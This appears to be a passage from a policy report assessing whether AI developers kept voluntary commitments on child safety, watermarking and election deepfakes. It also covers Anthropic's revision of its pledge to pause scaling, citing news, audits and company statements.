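Meta had signed the principles too. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that gave staff and contractors rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

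Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed and the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but declined to share the revised document. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

The passages are hard to explain as an error, given how many people had approved them. Meta's public policy banned sexualised role play with minors, but its internal policy permitted something close to it, and the people building and training the chatbots followed the internal policy. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the story appeared. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) pointed out that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public, and demanded the company's records.

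Meta pledged to combat abusive content and conduct throughout its AI products, and it probably fell short, although how far the pledge's definitions reach is open to dispute. The stated purpose of the principles includes preventing "other sexual harms against children", and most parents would be alarmed if an adult wrote to a child in the way Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to. Thorn's summary that October listed chatbots that sexually engage child users among the abusive tools that search engines should remove. Meta could argue that the principles are about offenders who misuse AI, and that a romantic conversation is not necessarily grooming text. Its internal rules also forbade chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

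The progress reports would not have revealed any of this. In its survey answers, Meta described how it trained its models to recognise and block prompts that sexualise children, but did not mention rules on romantic conversation. The reports also did not compare Meta's answers with its promises, which might have prompted a question about those rules.

Later in August, Meta told TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to supply information about how their companion chatbots affect children.

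A New Mexico jury found Meta liable in March 2026 for endangering young users, with a penalty of up to $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta said it would appeal. The state sued in 2023, before the pledge existed, over Meta's social networks in general. Still, the jury considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg and other executives had misled users, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. A company's public assurances about children can therefore matter in court even when no law required them.

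### Models on Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models they have built or adapted. Because it hosts these models, its most important duty under the principles is to limit how many of them can produce abuse imagery.

In July 2024, Portnoff's first report card showed no gaps in Civitai's work on one of the nine principles and some progress on four. Civitai had not started on two, and the other two did not apply. By the time of the annual report, Civitai had removed 258 models built to produce abuse imagery and blocked 380 attempts to upload more. It had also banned nudify tools and begun scanning images people generated on its servers.

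But Civitai still did not assess new models before hosting them, and it had not checked those already on the site. It relied largely on users to report bad models, and acknowledged that this could delay their removal. It also had not dealt with all versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that researchers had confirmed could generate abuse imagery. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024 this was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child abuse.

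Civitai said that no automated technology existed for assessing models in bulk, and that it lacked the hardware to run its own experimental method on the whole site. It expected to launch a trial version later in 2025. These are real obstacles for a small company with a vast number of uploads, but it could have held back the models already known to be dangerous until it had a fix, without assessing anything in bulk.

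Civitai's own account shows a serious shortfall. It is better documented than any other signatory's because Civitai reported four times and let Thorn list its gaps. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have no shortfalls, but readers cannot tell from the annual report.

### Grok and the companies that had not signed

The most serious publicised case involved xAI, which had made none of these promises. From late December 2025, people on Elon Musk's social network, X, used the company's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of real people, mostly women but sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

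Musk first blamed users, who he said would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal content. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse it, but subscribers still could. Five days later X announced technical restrictions on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general began another that week, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

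xAI breached neither Safety by Design nor the White House pledges, because it had signed neither. The Seoul commitments, which it had signed, focus on severe risks, so they are a poor fit for this case. xAI's terms did forbid users from sexualising children, but a rule for customers is not a promise to test a product before releasing it. Had xAI signed the April 2024 principles, the duties to test its image tools and combat abusive outputs would have applied directly.

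The official response thus depended little on which companies had made commitments. Ofcom and the Commission were enforcing laws that apply to X whether or not its sister company signs a pledge. For Mistral and Civitai, which had signed, the main consequence was a critical entry in a report.

### Why the totals do not measure compliance

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects the reports that American companies must make by law, received about 67,000 involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

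Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of NCMEC's AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected material while screening data for training. The principles require companies to find and report such material, so the high total does not show that they broke their promises on a huge scale. The total rises when a signatory searches its data thoroughly, and it omits any material held by signatories that don't look.

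The companies' own counts of child sexual abuse material are hard to compare. Anthropic reported 859 cases of users uploading such material in roughly a year, Google reported more than 600 in 2024, and Mistral reported none. Mistral may have had fewer offenders among its users, or it may have failed to detect them, especially since it had stopped using Thorn's service for recognising known images.

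The Internet Watch Foundation's count is closer to a measure of harm, but it doesn't show whose model made each video. Offenders can run openly available models on their own computers, where developers can't see the output, and some of those models came out before anyone signed the principles. The count could therefore have risen even if every signatory had kept its commitments from April 2024 onwards.

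## Watermarking pledges and the 2024 election accord

A mark inside a picture or video file can show whose model made it. Many leading developers promised to add such marks, first in commitments to the White House in 2023 and then in an accord on the 2024 elections. Most large developers now mark at least some of their output, but the marks often disappear before anyone sees them, and the promises did little to prevent that.

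### How a file carries a mark and loses it

Content Credentials is the main standard for provenance data, the record of how a file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, oversees it. A credential can name the camera, editing software or AI system behind a file. It also carries a cryptographic signature that reveals any changes to the credential.

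Anyone can delete this data, however. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that social media platforms often strip it from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Users can also remove it by accident. When The Decoder tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

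An invisible watermark consists of small changes to the picture or sound itself that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. It stays in copies of the file, even if a platform deletes the credentials. But compression, cropping, added noise and format conversion can weaken it, according to OpenAI. The EBU (2026), the European association of public broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss an AI image that someone had photographed on a screen. Most of these detectors recognise only their own company's output, so a negative result doesn't show that a file is real.

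A visible label is a logo, caption or notice that people can read. A logo inside the picture survives copying and compression, but users can crop it out, and websites offer to remove the one on Sora videos. If a platform puts its label beside the video, copies that people download and post elsewhere don't include it.

Some developers combine these methods and may also store a fingerprint, a code computed from the content, in a database. If someone strips out the credentials, a matching fingerprint can help recover them.

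### What the White House signatories promised

The 2023 White House commitment covers audio and visual content, including video, but not text. Companies promised to develop robust provenance systems, watermarking systems or both for content from their publicly available models within scope. They also promised tools to determine whether their own systems made a given file.

The commitment exempts content that people can easily distinguish from reality and content designed to be recognisably artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to models introduced after a company has developed its marking system, and it sets no deadline for developing that system.

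The stated aim was broader than the specific duties. It was to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated", as quoted in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). A company can meet the duties with a detector that only its own staff use, and social networks have no duty to keep a mark or show it to anyone.

### Which developers mark their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the companies' documentation and any available code for marks.

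Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) used machine-readable marks, although five of those marked only some images. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the image, but five of those let users avoid it, for instance by paying, so only four (8%) had a label that users could not switch off.

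Companies that had made the promise did much better. The five systems from White House signatories (ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio) all marked their images. Of the ten systems whose providers had built their own models, eight marked their images, compared with only 11 of the other 40.

Many of those 40 ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, and the watermark both developers use was often missing. So a developer can mark every image in its own app while other companies use its models to make unmarked ones. The true adoption rate may be slightly higher than 38%, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect an undocumented watermark without the matching detector.

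By late 2026 the large developers were marking more kinds of content. The table draws mainly on the EBU's survey of detectors, but the information on Anthropic's measures comes from Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

| Developer | Content it marks | Method | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID, an invisible watermark | Heavy compression or editing can defeat it |
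| OpenAI | Images, audio, video; text in the EU announced in October 2026 | Content Credentials and SynthID; a separate watermark for text | Public detector cannot check video |
| Meta | Content from its own tools, including its Muse Image model | Content Seal, an invisible watermark | Detector missed some cropped images |
| TikTok's owner, ByteDance | Images and video | Content Credentials and invisible watermarks | Older content may have no mark |
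| Anthropic | Text and generated media files from new models | Text watermark and signed metadata | Short or heavily rewritten text may escape |

ByteDance did not sign the 2023 commitment. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic signed it and have largely kept it, with some gaps. When the Post tested Sora in October 2025, the version for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials. OpenAI said it also put an invisible marker in Sora videos, but only its own staff could use the detector, so outsiders could not check whether the developer version included the marker. If it did not, OpenAI fell short of its commitment.

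Whether Meta fell short depends on what counts as a "robust" watermark. According to the EBU, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector failed to identify some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that its watermark was designed to survive common edits, but not heavy cropping. People often crop pictures, so a watermark that an ordinary crop can remove is hard to call robust. The EBU did not report how much of each picture Reuters cut away.

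### What platforms do with the marks

The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

The test used only one video, but these platforms process uploads automatically, so they probably lose the credentials routinely. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video, and they fell short of that in this test. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, so they broke no specific promise by not labeling the video, though their users also weren't told it was AI-generated.

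Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test that same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content users had made with its in-app generator. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

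In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media. This suggests that labelling can be reliable when the developer adds a standard mark and the platform reads it.

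Some of the failures began with the developer. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. This did not necessarily breach the White House commitment, which lets a company use a watermark instead. Meta had said it used one, but other platforms could not read it at the time because Meta had not shared the detector.

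These audits were an easy test for the platforms because they used content from well-known generators whose makers say they mark it. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no marks.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

A text watermark is embedded in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among several plausible next words, or parts of words, called tokens. The watermarking software uses a secret key to favour some choices slightly. A detector with the same key then checks whether the favoured choices appear more often than chance would explain.

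In a simple version, the key favours half of the available words at each step. A 200-word passage written by a person would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, and only about one such passage in a hundred would contain more than 116. A detector could therefore flag anything above 116 while wrongly flagging only about 1% of human passages. This works poorly on short passages because they contain too little evidence. Editing also weakens detection, because the editor's replacement words match the key only by chance.

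OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermarking tool for about two years without releasing it, according to Willison (2024), a software developer discussing a Wall Street Journal report. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had put images, video and sound first because they were widely considered riskier. It also said its text watermark was highly accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. But users could defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters.

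OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many false accusations across a huge volume of text. The company was instead studying signed metadata, which would produce no false alarms.

These are serious objections, especially the one about false accusations, since a student may be unable to prove they wrote an essay. The ease of evasion is a weaker reason, because users can also remove marks from images, and OpenAI marked those anyway. A watermark could still catch people who don't bother to remove it.

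Internal documents reported by the Journal suggest that OpenAI also had a commercial reason. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. In a separate survey that month, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI's August update did not mention the risk of losing users.

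The White House commitment and the 2024 election accord both left out text watermarks, so OpenAI broke neither pledge by withholding the tool. Its decision shows how a company may act when it has made no promise and would bear the disadvantages alone.

The EU's AI Act then required AI text providers in general to mark their output. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, would start marking text in the EU within weeks, while customers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in at once. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) when OpenAI sets it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

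These figures support OpenAI's caution about accuracy. A university that ran 10,000 essays written without AI through a detector with that error rate could expect it to wrongly flag about 100. The figures also make the watermark look more fragile than OpenAI's 2024 description did, though the company may since have changed its method or tested shorter passages.

Anthropic chose a wider rollout, marking text from Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026 everywhere it offers them. It warns that a mark may appear even if someone used Claude only to proofread or translate their own writing. Outside the EU, Anthropic faces the commercial risk that OpenAI asked its users about in 2023, because newer Claude models watermark text and ChatGPT does not have to.

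### How the law changed the pledges

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Businesses that use AI to produce deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

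California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day in August, requires AI providers with at least a million users in the state to offer a public detector for their own content. This closes one of the gaps in the White House commitment, which allowed a company to keep its detector private. Another California law, signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to make any data about a file's AI origin conspicuously available.

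Compliance was poor at first. On 12 August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS published a study of 13 companies that appeared to meet California's threshold. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator. The seven without detectors appeared to be violating California's law, which applied immediately. It was less clear whether they were violating EU law, because older systems were still within their four-month extension.

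The AI Act may change the practices of smaller providers more than those of the companies that made the pledges. In the 2025 study, nearly all the big developers already marked their images, but most of the other providers did not. The Act applies to those providers whether or not they signed a pledge, even if their software is open source. Enforcement may be difficult, because only three of the 40 apps and websites that Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig chose from search results had a provider in an EU country.

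### The Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI in elections. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies present. Twenty companies signed at first, and the total later reached 27, including X, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

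The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It therefore does not cover a chatbot's written answer that gives the wrong polling date. It also excludes models meant for research or mainly for businesses.

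The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024". Most of the verbs describe effort, such as "seeking to detect" and "working toward". The accord sets no targets or deadlines within the year and assigns no one to check what the signatories do. The companies could meet their promise of "transparency to the public" by publishing their policies, without reporting on their progress. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

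### What the companies reported

On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the signatories to ask what they were doing to carry out the accord. That September the accord's website published progress updates from companies that chose to send them. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for further information, and 12 responded.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assesses the answers. About 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website. Only six used all three opportunities: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, companies addressed about two thirds of the eight commitments when they reported, and three quarters in their replies to Warner.

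The table gives an example of the evidence on each step. OpenAI's entries come from its reply to Warner (Makanju 2024), and the rest come from the Brennan Center.

| Step | Accord's wording | Example of what companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | "Working toward" machine-readable marks | OpenAI had added Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 and a watermark to its experimental voice model |
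| 2. Assess models | "Assessing models in scope" | OpenAI's reply describes no assessment of its models' election risks |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | "Seeking to detect" it | X said its safety teams "remain alert" but described no specific method |
| 4. Respond to it | "Seeking to appropriately address" it | OpenAI let users report suspected violations in its store of custom chatbots |
| 5. Work across the industry | "Sharing best practices" | Stability AI cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative but no concrete contribution |
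| 6. Be open with the public | "Providing transparency to the public" | Fewer than half the signatories sent an update to the accord's own website |
| 7. Consult civil society | "Continuing to engage" | OpenAI held discussions with civil society groups and academics |
| 8. Educate voters | "Supporting efforts" | Google gave €25 million to the Global Fact Check Fund |

The Brennan Center rated each company's commitments as met, partly met, or not reported, and left out steps that didn't fit the company's business. It used the best of the company's three reports for each rating. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on several commitments, but every company had a substantial share of "partly met" ratings, often because its answer lacked detail.

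The Brennan Center's ratings are generous because it accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so a company could score well by describing its work persuasively. They may also be harsh, since a company that did useful work but never wrote about it would score badly. The ratings are therefore a good record of what each company reported, but only a rough guide to which companies kept the accord.

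A company that ignored all three requests did not necessarily breach the accord, because none of them came from the accord's text. Steps 3, 4 and 8 are so loosely worded that almost any activity would satisfy them. Step 2 is firmer, since a company either assessed its models for these risks or didn't, but OpenAI's silence about that step doesn't establish whether it did. For most of the accord, outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory complied.

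### Why few deepfakes would not prove success

The worst predictions for 2024 did not come true. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election, although there were incidents such as fake robocalls that imitated candidates. This does not show that the accord worked, because the year might have been fairly quiet even if the signatories had done nothing. Campaigns and foreign governments may have thought deepfakes were not worth the trouble, or found older methods easier, such as the "cheapfakes" made with ordinary editing that the accord mentions.

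The number of known deepfakes, like the number of reports of child abuse material, depends on how hard people look. A platform that neglected its promise to detect deepfakes would find fewer of them, making the election look less affected.

Several of the promised steps would not reduce the number of deepfakes. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from making a fake video, though it can help others identify it afterwards. Deepfakes can also be made with tools from companies that never signed, so a large number would not prove that the signatories broke their word. Judging the accord would require evidence of what each company did, such as how many of its generated images carried a watermark or how quickly it acted on reports. The accord did not require companies to publish either figure.

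### After the accord expired

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, before Germany's election in February 2025. Ahead of that election, researchers uncovered a network of websites carrying AI-generated disinformation, part of a Russian-linked campaign, according to Just Security. The accord no longer committed anyone to respond, but the conference helped to organise a roundtable to discuss it at its February 2025 meeting, with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society.

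It is unclear whether the companies agreed on a successor to the 2024 accord before the November 2026 US midterms. Some acted individually. Meta named AI transparency as one of its priorities for the midterms. YouTube began to label AI-generated videos automatically, using Content Credentials and SynthID, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026).

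California's detector requirement was also in force by then. Unlike the accord, it does not expire after an election, and it covers synthetic media on any subject. But it does not require developers to assess their models for election risks or to help educate voters, as the signatories promised in 2024.

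## How developers explain missed or altered commitments

A developer accused of breaking a promise usually gives one of six explanations. Outsiders need different evidence to check each one.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise did not apply | An exception in the original text | The company mentioned the exception only after someone complained | Google called its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" |
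| The wording was unclear | Earlier drafts or statements that show the intended meaning | Other passages that make sense only on the stricter reading | OpenAI called its rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex "ambiguous" |
| The company met the promise in substance | Results showing that the substitute worked as well | A danger that only the promised act would have revealed | Google relied on an older model's evaluations for Deep Think |
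| It was only late | Nobody needed the work sooner, and the extra time improved it | People had to make decisions without it | xAI published its full safety framework six months late |
| Circumstances changed | A relevant event after the date of the promise | The company had foreseen the event when it made the promise | Google cited global competition over AI when it dropped its weapons pledge |
| Keeping the promise alone would make nobody safer | Rivals would carry on regardless, and the company adds little to the total risk | Rivals would follow, or the company adds a lot of risk itself | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |

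Companies often combine these explanations. When Anthropic reported lapses in 2024, it said that the short delay had improved the late evaluations, that its replacements for the placeholder tests were stronger, and that its policy was ambiguous about whether replacing those tests required a formal update. These explanations are plausible, but Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which makes late evaluations less likely even if the work is done no faster.

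The claim that a promise is useless unless rivals also keep it is the hardest explanation to check, because it depends on what other companies would have done. Anthropic's pause pledge is the best test case because the company has published every version of the policy and one of the people behind the change has defended it at length.

### The old pledge and the new one

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said it would not assign a model a lower safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

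In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security. But a footnote allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Failure to meet this standard used to trigger a pause.

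Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has contained the risk or lost its lead.
- *Its competitors are safe.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

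Otherwise Anthropic may go ahead, provided that it explains its reasoning in one of its new Risk Reports.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes the remark. In the policy itself, Anthropic likewise argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the others will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

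Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the change was mostly meant to fix design flaws, and that neither a sudden rise in danger nor new disappointment about regulation prompted it.

Karnofsky thought the worst flaw concerned the next set of thresholds. Staff generally understood that a model crossing them would need protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public that he could see. This created the pressure he described, though he defends the decisions Anthropic made.

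Anthropic's statements suggest that such pressure could have mattered. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the security that the threshold required. But a company is more likely to be swayed by the consequences of an unwelcome answer when it has to rely on subjective judgement.

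Karnofsky argues that the new policy is more honest because it lets Anthropic say in a Risk Report that a risk is high without committing itself to stop. He also believes that no leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, and that it is better to admit this.

He thinks the new policy will also be more useful, because people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, work that required many departments to cooperate. He thinks this happened mainly because staff knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal, and less because of the threat of a pause. In his view, protection against states was too remote a goal to motivate staff in the same way.

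The early evidence on usefulness is mixed. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its new safety goals, but one was to launch research projects and the other was to complete an internal report. That month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. In July, however, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted reports, and now requires only that at least 200 employees see them.

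### What the critics reply

Karnofsky says that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise. Critics think the company did much more than give that impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

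Critics interpreted the original text differently. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before version 3.0, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. On either view, Anthropic encouraged people to expect more than it was prepared to do.

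Karnofsky is also not the best source on what Anthropic meant in 2023. He had helped develop the general idea of such policies with METR, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

Some critics said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Others objected that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for a pause as fixed, when its leaders could help create that support by calling for a pause. A defender answered that publishing the risks, and the safeguards the whole industry would need, helps build a case for regulation.

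Karnofsky's account of the pressure also supports a different remedy. If a company may be biased against an honest finding because the consequences would be too severe, it could remove those consequences, as Anthropic did, or let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic has moved some way towards outside review, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decision but not overrule it.

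Dropping the pledge was an open revision, because Anthropic announced it and had not already refused a pause that the pledge required. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

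### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI kept its safeguard requirements but added that it may adjust them if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

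| Policy | When rivals' conduct can loosen the rules | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Meet the four conditions above |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
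| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed, since it owes a delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are safe | Explain its reasoning, with approval from its board and the Trust if rivals' risks play a major role |

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can justify an exception. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. Karnofsky himself says it is very hard to know how capable and how well protected competitors' models are. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic may therefore proceed, while OpenAI's requirements stay in place.

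OpenAI's conditions are weaker than they look, because the company decides whether it has met them. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's safeguards, the standard could also be very low, since the clause applies only when those safeguards are poor.

### Testing the argument from competition

Suppose two companies, A and B, are both close to building a dangerous model, and each can pause or continue. In this invented example, the first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, counting both profit and safety, and the second shows the same for B.

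| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A promise by A to pause can still make sense if B is likely to copy whatever A does, because pausing then gives A 3 and continuing gives it 1. If B later announces that it will continue regardless, pausing gives A 0 and continuing still gives it 1. This new information gives A a good reason to change its promise.

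But if A knew from the start that B would never pause, nothing has changed by the time A withdraws. Competition is then only a reason why A should not have promised unconditionally. A may also have gained recruits and public trust from a promise it was never going to keep.

Anthropic is closer to this second position. It considered rivals in 2023 and refused to treat their dangerous models as an excuse. That year METR, in advice that Karnofsky quotes, suggested that such policies include an escape clause in case cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also says the poor prospects for regulation were not new.

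Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks that a company that paused during it would persuade few people and might seem to be raising a false alarm.

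The argument also depends on whether A gets 0 if it pauses alone. Say the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both companies pause and 10% if both continue. If A's pause alone would cut the chance to 6%, A might reasonably think the safety was worth the lost business, so the 0 should be higher. If the pause would raise the chance to 11%, because B is careless and A's safety research would stop, keeping the promise would do harm. Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic argued in its May 2025 footnote that it would add little to the risk if a rival was already being reckless. But if A and B both reason this way, both continue, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% instead of 2%.

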